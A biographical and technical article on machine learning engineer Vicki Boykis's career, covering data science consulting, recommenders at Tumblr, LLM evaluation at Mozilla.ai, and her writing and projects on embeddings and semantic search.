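# Vicki Boykis: career as a data scientist, machine learning engineer and technology writer

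## From economics to data science consulting, 2007 to 2020

Vicki Boykis is an American machine learning engineer who builds search and recommendation software and has written publicly about that work since the early 2010s. In the conference keynote *Build yourself flowers*, Boykis (2026) said that she now builds real-time personalization and search systems at Malachyte. On her website, she describes herself as a founding machine learning engineer at a startup. She also said in the keynote that she was no longer sure whether to call herself a data scientist, a machine learning engineer or an AI engineer. Companies use these titles loosely and the jobs overlap, but the work differs.

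A data analyst answers business questions from existing data, usually with spreadsheets and SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A data scientist uses statistics and programming to draw conclusions or make predictions. A machine learning engineer builds and runs the software that makes a trained model available to users. At a phone company that is losing customers, the analyst reports how many left last month and from which regions, the data scientist builds a model that estimates who will leave next month, and the engineer gets that model running every night on fresh data and is on call to fix it when it stops. WashU's *Data Scientist vs. Machine Learning Engineer* (2025), a university careers guide, makes a similar distinction, in which the scientist discovers a useful model and the engineer deploys it more widely or more efficiently. PNNL's *Machine Learning Engineering*,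 from a US national laboratory, places the engineer between the data scientists who develop algorithms and the software engineers who build data platforms.

In *What is Data Science?*, an episode of the podcast Test & Code, Boykis and the host discussed a simpler split between "A type" work (analysis) and "B type" work (building). She started firmly in analysis and by 2020 had moved most of the way to building, largely because it was hard to get models into production, the live system that users depend on.

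### Spreadsheets, then Hadoop

Boykis took an undergraduate degree in economics at Penn State and has no computer science background. The main source for her early years is her own account, especially the Weights & Biases podcast interview *Vicki Boykis — Machine Learning Across Industries*, which she gave while she was still a consultant. She went into economic consulting around the recession of 2007 and was happy to have found a job, especially one in her field. She used a lot of spreadsheets to track global trade and internal projects.

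Her next couple of jobs were also in data analytics, though in the interview she names no employer before Comcast, the cable and internet company. In her 2019 essay *Data science is different now*, Boykis remembers this period as mostly waiting for SQL queries to finish and cleaning up Excel files, while reading about Facebook's data science team on the forum Hacker News and dreaming. In May 2012 she complained on Twitter about how Excel formats numbers.

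That year she joined a team of analysts and engineers that was moving some of its data processing from Oracle to Hadoop because the old system could not handle the volume. She does not name the company in the essay, but in the interview she says she first worked with Hadoop at Comcast in 2012, which is consistent with the essay.

Oracle sells a conventional database, which typically keeps its tables on one large server and lets users query them with SQL. When data arrives faster than that server can process it, a bigger server helps only for a while. Hadoop splits files into blocks, stores copies of them across many ordinary machines in a storage layer called HDFS, and runs the computation on the machines that hold the data. The programmer writes the computation in two parts. A "map" step runs on many machines at once and turns each record into a labeled value. Hadoop then groups the values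 that share a label, and a "reduce" step combines them. To count support calls by city, the map step would emit the pair (city, 1) for every call, and the reduce step would add up the ones for each city.

Programmers usually wrote these steps in Java, and even a simple count took a fair amount of code. An analyst who could once query Oracle with a line or two of SQL now had to wait for an engineer. Hive and Pig shortened the wait by translating simpler code into map and reduce jobs. Hive accepts queries in a language very close to SQL, while Pig accepts short scripts that list the steps in order, such as load, filter, group and count.

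Boykis volunteered to be the first analyst to try them. Her main reason, she says, was that she did not want to wait for engineering work to finish before she could get at her own data. She also wanted to be a data scientist, because data scientists had a mysterious aura, ran cool experiments and got a MacBook for work.

She struggled with Hadoop at first, and in August 2012 she asked Twitter whether there was a "Hadoop for Complete Morons", since the version for idiots was not helping. Hive was still new and had early problems, and her frustration with using SQL alone on Hadoop led her to programming. She went online to learn Python, which she later said had served her extremely well. She also reviewed her college statistics and made a lot of command-line mistakes in HDFS. There was no formal way to learn data science then, she recalls, so she watched what other people did, went to meetups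 and tried to work out what job descriptions meant. Experts were struggling with Hadoop too. In *Strata 2016 and the rise of New Data*, Boykis (2016) estimated that 90% of the talks at a big industry conference in 2013 were about configuring Hadoop clusters so they didn't break.

She did not use these tools for long, but she kept programming. By 2016 she was writing that people had figured out Hive was slow, and PyData's speaker page *Vicki Boykis* lists her talk *Replacing Hadoop with Your Laptop*. Her website lists Comcast among the places where she worked on machine learning and recommender systems, software that selects and orders items for a particular user. That sounds grander than the SQL she describes in the interview, but she also says there that the job led to sampling, programming and larger-scale data science, so her role probably grew.

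### The first data science job, an MBA and CapTech

After Comcast, she took what she calls a data science job, at an employer she did not name in the interview. She probably started in about 2013, since she wrote in the 2019 essay that she had been established in data science for six years, and she jokes in the note above the transcript of her 2026 keynote that generating its content took 13 years.

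She finished an MBA at Temple University in the fall of 2015, according to a news item from CapTech (2017), the consulting firm that by 2017 employed her as a data scientist in Philadelphia. If the 2013 date is right, she was probably working while she studied. The earliest firm date for her at CapTech is October 2017, and by May 2018 the firm listed her as "manager and data scientist" (CapTech, 2018). Her PyData biography describes her as a consultant with projects in healthcare, education, media and finance. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for machine learning teams, later introduced her as a senior consultant in machine learning and engineering.

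### A consulting project from start to finish

Clients usually began with a question, such as whether sales were going up or down, and why. Boykis would work backward from the question and tell the client that it did not yet have the data to answer it, or a platform where anyone could reliably check the numbers from month to month. She expected any project to involve churn, meaning how many customers are leaving, why, and how much money that costs each month.

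She describes being thrown into an unfamiliar company, where she first had to observe which tools people used and who the key people were. Some of those people did not want the project, and others favored it without understanding it, so a good part of the job was talking to them and building the case. At the larger clients, the data scientists, data engineers and project managers sat in separate teams. She talked to all of them, but they did not necessarily talk to each other. Projects went best when she worked in one group with a developer, a data scientist and a project manager.

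Next she gathered the data, and much of this work was not technical either. For a churn model, somebody has to ask the customer support team whether customers who call in are more likely to leave, then collect whatever records the team has been keeping by hand. Much of what she delivered was the pipelines that brought this data together in a data lake, a large store of raw files in their original formats. People soon lose track of what is in a data lake, and almost every company she had talked to over five years wanted a way to manage metadata, meaning records of what each table contains, when it last changed and whether the company is allowed to use it.

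In a January 2019 tweet, Boykis said that over the previous two years, moving, monitoring and counting data to feed machine learning had taken up 85% of any given project, and the machine learning itself 15%. She offered this as a personal anecdote, and it is best read as one. She had worked at companies that had no data science before she arrived, and a company with clean, well-documented tables would presumably spend a smaller share of its projects on preparing data.

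Then she could choose a model. For churn she mostly used two old and fairly simple methods, logistic regression and decision trees. Logistic regression gives each fact about a customer a weight, adds up the weighted facts into a score *z*, and converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)). Each weight translates directly into a change in the odds of leaving. If the weight on "called support this month" is 0.7, a call doubles the odds, since *e*^0.7 is about 2, and a customer who would otherwise have a 10% chance of leaving (odds of 1 to 9) goes to about 18% (2 to 9). A decision tree finds the yes-or-no question that best separates past leavers from stayers, perhaps whether the customer has been with the company for less than a year, and then does the same within each resulting group. Each branch of the tree ends in a group with its own rate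 of leaving.

Boykis chose between decision trees and logistic regression partly by audience. Executives can follow a tree at a glance and discuss its branches in a meeting. If the client only needed a yes or no for each customer, she thought logistic regression was a little better. This is a rule of thumb about presentation, and the difference in clarity can be overstated. INFORMS (2025), a professional society for operations research, recommends logistic regression for churn because its weights show how much each factor matters. Boykis also considered software, and found Python's support for decision trees weak next to that of R, a language built for statistics. Python's standard machine learning library did include decision trees, so her complaint is more convincing as a criticism of the quality of the diagrams, which were her reason for using a tree.

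Boykis had not seen anyone use deep learning to predict customer churn. She said companies were impressed if you could ship a model at all.

Models went into production "many sprints later", a sprint being a work period of a week or two. A model first had to be packaged so that other software could use it. Boykis increasingly saw teams put the model in a container, a bundle of the program and everything it needs to run, and make it available as a web service that takes a customer's details and returns a prediction. But most of her clients' models ran in batches, scoring many customers at once on a schedule. After launch, the incoming data can drift away from the data used to build the model, and predictions get worse without any visible error. She considered monitoring for this an unsolved problem at the time, and most people still just checked the database to make sure the incoming data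 looked all right.

Boykis and her colleagues began handing over a project well before it ended. They worked alongside a data scientist or a team at the client, taught them along the way, and chose technologies the client's staff already knew so that they could manage the work afterwards. Deciding what to promise at the start was harder, because she could not guarantee that a first model would be accurate, and adding data sometimes made a model worse. So she measured against whatever figures the client already had, and told clients that she could make the process around the model clearer even if she couldn't say how much the model would improve.

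### Why she moved toward engineering

By the time of the Weights & Biases interview, Boykis was moving away from data science, which she called ironic given how long she had spent getting into it. She explained that plenty of pure analysis jobs remained, but as the amount of data grew, companies wanted reproducible results, which require pipelines that run reliably from end to end. When the host asked for the biggest challenge in real-world machine learning, she answered, "Putting stuff in production." A team has to check the incoming data, store it in the right format, plan for drift and connect the model to whatever uses it. She spent much of her own time finding out why one service could not reach another through a company firewall.

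The host also wondered whether she was just seeing companies that were further behind. That is plausible, since a firm with working pipelines has less reason to hire a consultant to build them. Boykis thought expectations had changed across the industry, and pointed to a well-known yearly chart of data tools that had grown from a quarter of a page in 2011 and 2012 to about five hundred logos. The chart is decent evidence that the tools had multiplied. It is weaker evidence that engineering had overtaken analysis as the main difficulty everywhere, and her claim is strongest for the kind of company that hired her.

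Boykis (2022), in *How I learn machine learning*, calls herself a lifelong generalist who has felt most useful in jobs where she could work on both the model and the infrastructure that runs it. She had also realized, "painfully", that most machine learning work is software engineering fundamentals and grunt work. At the time of the interview, she was using GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for a personal project that would complete a venture capitalist's blog post from its opening sentences. It was almost finished, but took five minutes to produce an answer. In 2020 she left consulting for Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, where she would work as a machine learning engineer on Tumblr.

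## Recommendation and language-model jobs, 2020 to 2026

At Automattic, Boykis went from advising other companies' teams to changing a live product herself. She left in July 2022 after two years. That month she published *Looking back at two years at Automattic and Tumblr*, in which she called the work the most meaningful and fun of her career up to then. WordPress.com hosts blogs, and Tumblr is a social network where people follow blogs and repost what they like. Nobody can read more than a tiny fraction of what appears on either site, so software is needed to select which posts each reader sees.

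### How a recommender chooses posts

Large recommenders usually choose in stages because careful scoring is slow. Suppose a site has 100 million posts and its best model needs a millisecond to score one. Scoring them all for a single reader would take more than a day. So the first stage, called candidate generation, uses a fast method to cut the posts down to a few hundred, for example recent posts from blogs that similar readers follow. A slower model then ranks these candidates by how likely the reader is to enjoy each one. Search engines do much the same. *Neural rerankers*, a guide from the search software company Vespa, reserves the most compute-intensive models for small candidate sets because they need a separate run for every document. The drawback is that the ranking model can't recover a good post that candidate generation missed.

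Both stages need some way to tell that two things are alike. Boykis's advice in the retrospective is to use cosine similarity when in doubt. It compares two lists of numbers *a* and *b* by the angle between them:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

If three readers give one blog 2, 1 and 0 likes and a second blog 20, 10 and 0, the two blogs have a cosine similarity of 1, the maximum, because their likes are in the same proportions. The second blog's having ten times as many likes makes no difference. A third blog with 0, 1 and 2 likes from the same readers has a similarity of only 0.2 to the first. This measure is useful for recommendations because a raw count of shared likes would favor blogs that are already popular.

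Boykis thinks recommender systems rely on a lot of math but need just as much human judgment at the final stages. For example, someone has to decide whether a feed can show ten posts in a row from one blog, or whether to recommend a new blog before it has any likes. In *What I did in 2022* (2023), she lists content classification and filtering among her Tumblr tasks in March 2022, along with ranking and personalized recommendations.

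To find out whether a change helps, a team runs an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version and the rest the old one. Small improvements take many users to detect. If 5.0% of readers repost something with the old version and 5.5% with the new one, with 10,000 readers in each group, the gap is only about 1.6 times its standard error and could easily be due to luck. With 100,000 in each group, it is about five times the standard error, and luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Even then, the test only shows that people reposted more, which isn't quite the same as liking the site more.

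Automattic seems to have expected its engineers to handle all of this. In October 2021 it advertised for a colleague in the same field, under the title *Senior Machine Learning Engineer (Search and Recommendations)*. The engineer would analyze user behavior, build the algorithms, data pipelines and backend services, and measure the results with A/B tests.

### PHP, caches and "Hello world"

Much of the job was ordinary web programming. WordPress.com and Tumblr are both monoliths, meaning that most of each site is one large program, written in PHP, an old and unglamorous web language. A recommender can do its calculations elsewhere, but the PHP code controls what appears on the page. Boykis found that an engineer who avoided PHP could not make important changes or even get to an A/B test.

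In *2021 Work Recap, or the conjoined triangles of success* (2022), she describes switching between four languages on an average day: PHP, Python, Scala and Java. She used Spark, which processes large datasets across many machines, and learned Flink, which processes events as they arrive. She also "broke and fixed" Airflow, which runs jobs on a schedule. She had never worked so hard, and she loved it. She writes that she had been unhappiest in jobs that included weeks alone with very fashionable technology, because she needs users and colleagues to react to what she builds.

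She also recommends getting to know Redis, with the Wu-Tang Clan pun "Cache rules everything around me." Redis keeps data in memory, which programs can read much faster than a disk. Typically, a scheduled job works out each reader's recommendations in advance and saves them in the cache. When the reader opens the site, the PHP code reads the finished list without waiting for a model. The list can be stale by then, so the team has to decide how much freshness to give up for speed.

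Boykis would rather ship a program that only prints "Hello world", complete with network connections, monitoring and automatic deployment, than have a complex model that sort of works on her own machine. She calls the first "infinitely more useful", which is an exaggeration because the program does nothing for users, but starting with it makes sense. If a trivial program can't reach the database, the cause is almost certainly the network or a missing permission, and an engineer can find it quickly. An engineer who builds the model first runs into the same problem months later, and then has to work out whether the model, the data or the network is the cause. Boykis had spent a lot of her time as a consultant on problems like this. The advice is weaker when nobody knows whether a useful model is possible, because a week of rough experiments may then save the team from building a service for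 a model that doesn't work.

Once a service works, the team can also keep improving its model, and that work doesn't really end. A programmer can check that a button saves a post, but can't check a recommender the same way because no list of posts is the correct one for a reader. Boykis drew this contrast in a 2024 talk at PyCon Italia, which she published on her *Tech Blog*. She explained that programmers start with the rules in ordinary software, whereas in machine learning they start with data and build a model that suggests the rules. They look at the results, change one thing and repeat until they are happy. In 2022, while still working on Tumblr, she had told the host of *Human in the Loop*, a podcast from the Python tools distributor Anaconda, that machine learning was in its "steam-powered days".

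### Duo Security

In August 2022 Boykis started at Duo, which makes software that checks people's identities when they log in. Anaconda gives her title there as senior machine learning engineer. In 2022 Boykis said she was building out machine learning platform infrastructure, the shared systems that other engineers use to train and run models. Little else about the job is public. On her website she groups Duo with the jobs where she worked on machine learning and recommenders, but her 2022 description is more specific and dates from the time.

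### Evaluating language models at Mozilla.ai

By 2024, Boykis had moved to Mozilla.ai, a company Mozilla set up to work on open-source AI. On her website, she describes the job as work on large language models (LLMs) and the infrastructure to run them. The best-documented part of the job is evaluation, which means testing how well a model performs.

*LLM evaluation at scale with the NeurIPS Large Language Model Efficiency Challenge*, by Mozilla.ai's team, explains why LLMs are difficult to evaluate. Researchers can test a model that looks for lung cancer in X-rays by comparing its answers with doctors' diagnoses. Recommendations are harder to test because people disagree about what is relevant. An LLM might summarize, translate, write code and tell stories, and each task has many acceptable answers. It can also answer the same prompt differently each time, as Mozilla's *Evaluating LLM models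 at scale* points out.

Automatic scores are of limited help. ROUGE, a common measure for summaries, counts the words that a model's summary shares with one a person wrote. If the person wrote "The company lost money," a model that writes "The firm made a loss" is right but matches only one of the four words, while one that writes "The company made money" is wrong but matches three. Longer texts and better metrics reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

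Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem but have others. MMLU, a popular one, covers 57 tasks from elementary mathematics to law. Software libraries implement it differently, so the same model can get different scores, and a model's score will be too high if the questions have leaked into its training data. The test is also hard to describe accurately. Mozilla.ai's team explains the usual "few-shot" setting as giving the model five chances to answer, but it ordinarily means putting five worked examples in the prompt.

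#### One model, one GPU, one day

In November 2023 Mozilla.ai helped to judge a competition linked to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Entrants had 24 hours to fine-tune an existing open model (train it further on selected data) on a single graphics processor (GPU). They could use either the Nvidia A100, a chip for heavy computing, or the much cheaper RTX 4090, which is mainly for gamers and has less memory. The organizers wanted to show that people without a large computing cluster could do useful work on large language models, and to encourage them to do it publicly.

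Many entrants saved memory with a method like LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. A 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can instead train two smaller tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and add their product to the original, so only 65,536 numbers need training, about 0.4% as many.

Mozilla.ai's team checked that each entry it reviewed used an approved base model and openly available data with no LLM-generated text. The team also repeated the fine-tuning for some entries and tested the resulting models with HELM, a framework from Stanford. The final score was the geometric mean of a model's win rates against other models on each task. With two tasks, a model that won 90% of the time on one and 10% on the other would score √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, while one that won half the time on both would score 0.5. Because the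 scoring favored models with consistent results and some of the final tasks were secret, it isn't surprising that every team aimed for a model that did well across many tasks.

The judges' biggest infrastructure lesson was that reproducing someone else's model is hard, even when that person supplies a container. One container was 100 gigabytes because it held several versions of the training data. Training runs could take more than 15 hours, and at first the team saved progress only in temporary storage, so a crash could erase it all. One evaluation stopped halfway, apparently because HELM was fetching its test data from a server that was down. The team had to install a new version of HELM and rebuild its own container.

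The write-up covers the team's work and is not good evidence of what Boykis herself did in the competition. Mozilla's blog does not list its summary of the competition under her name. The only post it lists there is *Open source in the age of LLMs*.

#### From lm-buddy to Lumigator

In *Everything I did in 2024*, Boykis says she spent the year designing, building, open-sourcing and naming Lumigator, an application for evaluating LLMs.

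Lumigator grew out of an earlier Mozilla.ai library, lm-buddy. An engineer wrote a settings file and started a fine-tuning or evaluation job from the command line, and lm-buddy tracked the job's inputs and outputs. The company's needs shifted from fine-tuning to evaluation, and *Let’s build an app for evaluating LLMs*, a Mozilla.ai post about Lumigator's design, explains that the team wanted an easier way to run and compare models. Users could control Lumigator through a web interface or from their own code. A team could install it on its own machines, test models on its own data and compare the scores. It worked with downloaded models and with commercial ones from OpenAI and Mistral.

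The team began with summarization and tried to make most of the technical choices for the user, who presumably just wanted to pick a model. It ran the jobs with Ray, a system for spreading Python programs over many machines, rather than Spark, which Boykis had used at Automattic. Spark is good at applying one operation to large amounts of data, but it was designed for ordinary processors, and Ray is better at handling GPUs and running several different jobs at once.

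At the time of the design post, Lumigator focused on offline evaluation, where a team compares a model's output with reference answers before release. In online evaluation, the team observes how people use the model after release. The results can differ, so a good Lumigator score was a reason to try a model on users but didn't guarantee that they would like it.

Boykis probably wrote at least part of the design post. It thanks eleven people who were "also working on building Lumigator", and she isn't among them. Its passage about how LLM tools connect to each other also matches, almost word for word, one she quotes as her own in her review of the year. The thanks also show that she did not build the application alone.

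In the PyCon Italia talk, she suggested starting with something simpler, which she called a "vibe check". This meant choosing one task that matters to the business, doing a few examples by hand and comparing them with the model's answers. Her example was a model that assigns topics to articles about art. For Michelangelo it offered "Renaissance", which is true but useless in a collection where every artist is from the Renaissance. A person can spot that right away and adjust the prompt. A handful of examples won't reliably show whether one model is slightly better than another, so she also recommended offline metrics for that comparison.

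By the end of 2024 she was convinced that many small models did better on specific business tasks than a single very large one. General models have improved a lot since, so the claim is less certain now. She also admitted that after a year of testing LLMs, she still struggled to work out what they were useful for.

### Malachyte

In *2025 in review* (2025), Boykis writes that she started a job as a founding machine learning engineer that March. She doesn't name the company, but it is almost certainly Malachyte, because she said in her April 2026 keynote that she worked there.

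Malachyte sells personalization software to online shops. Co-founders Sidd Motwani and Ian Anderson had spent the previous decade working on personalization at Spotify, according to Motwani's *Behavior Intelligence for "Cold Start" Retail* (2026). "Cold start" is the problem of recommending things to someone with no history, such as a first-time visitor. The software adapts to shoppers during their first visit and needs no cookies, logins or existing customer data, according to Daily Research News Online's *Funds for eCommerce Behavior Tracker Malachyte* (2026). The company raised $10 million in seed funding in August 2026, in a round led by Bessemer Venture Partners, according to PYMNTS's *Spotify Vets’ eCommerce-Focused AI Startup Raises $10 Million*.

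Boykis was thinking about cold start before she joined Malachyte. In her review of 2024, she predicted that LLMs would be added to traditional recommenders without replacing them, partly because they can sort and retrieve items without any record of a user's behavior. There is no public information about which parts of Malachyte's system she has built. At the end of 2025, she wrote that she had been staring at error logs from across the stack, as on any small young team. She considered this good news because people who care about error logs have users who mind if the system breaks.

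## Explaining search and embeddings by building them

At one of these jobs, Boykis started working with embeddings, and the usual explanations didn't make much sense to her. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, an image or a user, and similar things get similar lists. She began a blog post to sort the subject out, and over about a year it grew into *What are embeddings?*, a free text of more than 70 pages. She found writing it grueling. It contains no new research, as Boykis (2023) said when she announced it in her newsletter that June. She also built two search engines that use embeddings, one for books and one for paintings.

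### What Are Embeddings?

Boykis had looked for a good general introduction and found only academic papers for specialists and shallow marketing from vendors. On the text's website, she recommends only the first two chapters to product managers and curious beginners, since these require just a rough idea of how apps work. She suggests that engineers who have to run a system also read the fifth, on embeddings in production. The third and fourth chapters explain the machine learning and require some knowledge of linear algebra and Python. She left out the latest generative models and most of the fast-growing field of vector databases.

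The running example is Flutter, an imaginary social network where birds post "flits". Boykis starts with the business problem that birds will leave if they never discover anything interesting, then asks how a computer could tell that two flits are alike. Her sample data is three quotations about birds, including Langston Hughes's lines about holding fast to dreams.

The simplest method gives every word its own column, with a 1 if the flit contains the word and a 0 if it doesn't. A million different words need a million columns, nearly all zeros. TF-IDF, a method from the 1970s, weights each word by multiplying its share of the flit's words by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of flits and *n* is the number that contain the word. "Dreams" makes up 2 of the 16 words in the Hughes flit and appears in neither of the others, so its weight is 2/16 × log 3, or about 0.06 with base-10 logarithms.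 "Bird" appears in all three, so it doesn't help tell them apart, and its weight is 0 because log 1 is 0.

TF-IDF still doesn't capture the relationship between "bird" and "wings". Word2Vec, which Google researchers published in 2013, learns this from context. In the version Boykis programs, the model predicts a missing word from the two words on each side of it. For "No bird ___ too high", the answer is "soars". After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's numbers to reduce the error, and words that fit similar gaps end up with similar embeddings. Boykis writes the code in PyTorch, a library for neural networks. She tells readers that another library, Gensim, is better for practical work, but it hides the steps she wants them to see.

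The text is less clear about word order. Boykis points out that older methods can't distinguish "The dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog", and presents Word2Vec as the improvement. But Word2Vec gives each word one fixed embedding, so a program that averages the embeddings in each sentence gets the same result for both. BERT, a 2018 Google model that she covers later, produces different results for the two sentences because its embedding for a word depends on the rest of the sentence.

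*An app for discovering poetry using embedding-based semantic retrieval* credits Boykis's research as a major source of information and calls her book search engine excellent. This is the opinion of only one reader, though that reader went on to build something similar.

### Embeddings got bigger

Boykis wrote about fundamentals so that the text would last, but one claim dated quickly. In 2023 she wrote that embeddings of 200 to 300 numbers, or dimensions, were fairly common in industry, and that larger ones brought diminishing returns. She called this out of date in a September 2025 post, *How big are our embeddings now and why?* The current version of the text puts the diminishing returns somewhere beyond 768 dimensions and links to that post.

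The figure of 768 comes from BERT, which splits each embedding into 12 parts of 64 numbers and processes them in parallel with separate "attention heads". Many later models copied the size. Companies had usually trained their own embedding models and kept the details private, but now they could download a standard one from the model-sharing site Hugging Face or pay OpenAI for embeddings with 1,536 dimensions. By the time of the post, some models used 4,096. At four bytes per number, a million embeddings take up 1.2 gigabytes with 300 dimensions and about 16 gigabytes with 4,096.

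Boykis saw signs that the growth was slowing. Some developers train models to put the most important information in the first few dimensions, so users can cut off the rest and lose little.

In a Hacker News discussion of *How big are our embeddings now and why?*, one reader objected that embedding models are separate from LLMs, so bigger LLMs shouldn't require bigger embeddings. Another replied that an LLM learns its embedding layer together with the rest of the network. That is true, but the layer is internal to the LLM, while a search engine needs a model that outputs one embedding for a whole text. The first reader is right that the two sizes don't have to match, but they often do because developers now build many embedding models out of LLMs.

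### Two-tower retrieval

A keyword search engine finds items that contain the user's words. Semantic search matches the meaning of the query, so a search for "chocolatey hazelnut goodness" should find Nutella even if its description uses none of those words. Boykis builds semantic search with a two-tower architecture, which she calls her equivalent of the flowers that the Dutch artist Rachel Ruysch painted for more than 60 years. It has three steps:

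1. Compute an embedding for every item in advance.
2. Compute an embedding for the query when the user enters it.
3. Compare the query's embedding with those of the items and return the closest.

The comparison usually uses cosine similarity, the measure she had recommended after her time at Tumblr. It divides the dot product of the two lists by the product of their lengths. The dot product multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

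Suppose the query's embedding is (1, 2) and there are two items, (2, 3) and (3, −1). For (2, 3), the top of the fraction is 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 8 and the bottom is √5 × √13, or about 8.06, so the similarity is about 0.99. For (3, −1), the top is 3 − 2 = 1 and the bottom is √5 × √10, or about 7.07, so the similarity is about 0.14. The search engine would put (2, 3) first. A score of 0 usually means that the two items have little to do with each other, though Boykis suggests in *What are embeddings?* that it is probably a reason to try a different measure.

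The design is fast because the slow model processes the items before anyone searches. The original BERT had to process two sentences together to compare them. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took about 50 million runs of the model, or 65 hours, according to a figure Boykis quotes in her 2025 post. With separate embeddings, the model runs only 10,000 times, once per sentence, and the comparisons are simple arithmetic. But the model has to summarize each item without access to the user's query, so large sites tend to use two towers for candidate generation and a slower model for the final ranking.

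Comparing a query with millions of embeddings takes a lot of computation, so many systems use an index called HNSW to avoid most of the comparisons. HNSW links each embedding to some of its near neighbors. A search starts at one embedding, moves to the neighbor closest to the query, and repeats this until no neighbor is closer than the current embedding. Extra layers with fewer embeddings and longer links let the search cover most of the distance in a few jumps. It can miss the best match, but it usually finds very good ones.

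### Viberary and Rijksearch

Boykis built Viberary in 2023 to find books by mood, or "vibe". She used the same basic design, but changed almost every component, for Rijksearch, a search engine for paintings in Amsterdam's Rijksmuseum that she presented in her 2026 keynote.

| | Viberary | Rijksearch |
|---|---|---|
| Items | About 800,000 documents from Goodreads | About 2,000 paintings |
| Input to the model | Reviews, titles and descriptions | Images and catalog text |
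| Embedding model | A small open model on her own server | Gemini, through Google's online service |
| Index | Redis Search | Redis vector sets |
| Web application | Python, with Flask | Go |

Viberary began as a recommender, but recommenders need information about the user, and Boykis did not want to collect personal data. Instead, she had users describe what they were in the mood for, which made it a search problem. The book data came from a research collection that academics had scraped from Goodreads between 2017 and 2019. It was mostly in English and had no newer books.

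In the keynote, Boykis says the embedding model was MiniLM, a small, popular model with 384 dimensions. In her earlier, more detailed account, *Retro on Viberary*, Boykis (2024) explains that MiniLM's results were "just so-so" and that she switched to a model from the MSMarco family, which had been trained on sample Bing searches. It suited the job better because it was designed for short queries and longer documents. But it had 768 dimensions, which doubled the storage and slowed the search. Computing all the embeddings took about 20 minutes on a rented GPU, and loading them into Redis took about a minute. The model was too slow when she tested the site under heavy traffic, so she converted it to ONNX, a format that lets models run faster.

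Users were harder to deal with. They didn't know what to type into a search box for moods, and her first results page numbered the books from zero, as programmers do, which confused everyone else. She removed the numbers, linked the titles to the books and added buttons with sample queries, based partly on Netflix's very specific genres. It was also hard to tell how good the results were. A search for funny science fiction with feeling returned Isaac Asimov and Haruki Murakami, and she thought both "kind of" made sense. She shut the site down in January 2024. It was losing more than $100 a month, and a better model would have needed much more infrastructure than she had time to build.

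The data for Rijksearch took more work than the basic application. The museum publishes records of about 800,000 objects in an XML format that was new to Boykis, and some had titles in the wrong language or other errors. She chose a set of 17th-century Dutch paintings because it was the most visually striking. Vector sets store embeddings directly in Redis without a separate search index. The programmer Simon Willison notes on his blog that they first shipped in May 2025, so they weren't an option for Viberary. Go took her the longest to learn. AI tools helped her with it and wrote some of the front end, but she drew on her own experience for the architecture.

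The results were uneven. "Chill dude" returned a man with a dancing dog, which pleased her. "Pensive" returned a philosopher in his study but also a boy with a golf club, and "flower party" returned flowers but no party.

Then Boykis searched for "boat" and got the same picture, which had a pyramid in it, in every position. She checked the import, the embeddings, the index and the web server and found nothing wrong. She traced the problem to her choice of an art category with only 100 objects, all of which were similar to the query. A search like this returns the closest items it has, even if none is what the user wants. Her explanation accounts for a wrong picture better than for a repeated one, so duplicate records may also have contributed.

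### Three billion vectors

Boykis then tested how far simple comparison would scale. She had seen an online exchange between the Google engineer Jeff Dean and someone who wanted to query 3 billion vectors (lists of numbers, such as embeddings). *Querying 3 billion vectors* (Boykis, February 2026) describes her own attempt on a MacBook. She generated 3,000 random document vectors and 1,000 query vectors, each with 768 dimensions, and compared every query with every document using the dot product, the numerator of the cosine formula.

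A simple Python loop made the 3 million comparisons in 1.99 seconds. Three billion documents are a million times as many as the 3,000 in this test, so the same loop would take about 1.99 million seconds, or 23 days.

Next she vectorized the calculation, passing both tables of numbers to the numerical library NumPy in one operation. NumPy does the arithmetic in fast compiled code and avoids Python's overhead on each comparison. This took 0.0107 seconds, about 186 times faster. With 3 million documents it took 12.85 seconds, which suggests about 3.6 hours for 3 billion. (The post gives 3,216 minutes, but a thousand times 12.85 seconds is about 214 minutes.) In April 2026 Boykis complained that coding agents, AI programs that write and run code, didn't vectorize calculations like this unless she asked.

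The timing also suggests that Rijksearch doesn't need HNSW. A computer can compare one query with all 2,000 paintings in about a millisecond, and sending the query to Google for its embedding almost certainly takes longer.

At 3 billion documents, the document vectors alone take up about 9.2 terabytes, far more than a laptop can hold in memory, even with four bytes per number (half of NumPy's default). The post's figure of 8 million gigabytes is too high because it multiplies the number of documents by the number of queries. Boykis suggested processing the vectors in batches and writing results to disk, or using a faster language or a specialized library.

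In surprisetalk's Hacker News thread *Querying 3B Vectors*, one reader recommended reducing each number to a single bit and reported 1.6 billion comparisons per second with this method. At that rate, the whole job would take about half an hour. The document vectors would shrink to 288 gigabytes, but the results would be less accurate. Another reader pointed out that for a one-off job, reading through all the vectors in order may be best, because building an index takes about as much work as running many queries. With enough machines, the search can be much faster. *SQL-Native Vector Search at Billion Scale in Presto*, by Xu, Gao and colleagues, reports indexing and searching 1 billion vectors in under two and a half minutes on 200 workers. Their system found the true closest match 96.6% of the time.

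Boykis stopped before trying any of the larger optimizations because she realized she didn't know exactly what the problem was. She didn't know whether there was one query or a thousand, whether the user wanted every score or only the best matches, or whether the job would ever run again. The answers change the size of the task. A thousand queries against 3 billion documents produce 3 trillion scores, which would fill 12 terabytes, while the ten best matches for each query come to only 10,000 scores. She concluded that "nailing down the requirements" had become the hardest part, rather than the technical solution.

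## Essays, newsletter and talks

Boykis's blog includes the post about 3 billion vectors, her 2019 essay on data science careers and the written versions of her talks. From 2019 to 2021 she wrote a newsletter, often several times a week. In most of this writing she defends the ordinary parts of technical work against the fashionable ones.

### Normcore Tech

"Normcore" is a fashion term for deliberately plain clothes. Someone had told Boykis that she owned the "Normcore Data Science niche", and she thought no one had described her approach better. In *Welcome to Normcore Tech*, Boykis (2019) promised readers a few paragraphs about technology and some links, twice a week. Each issue would take her half an hour to write.

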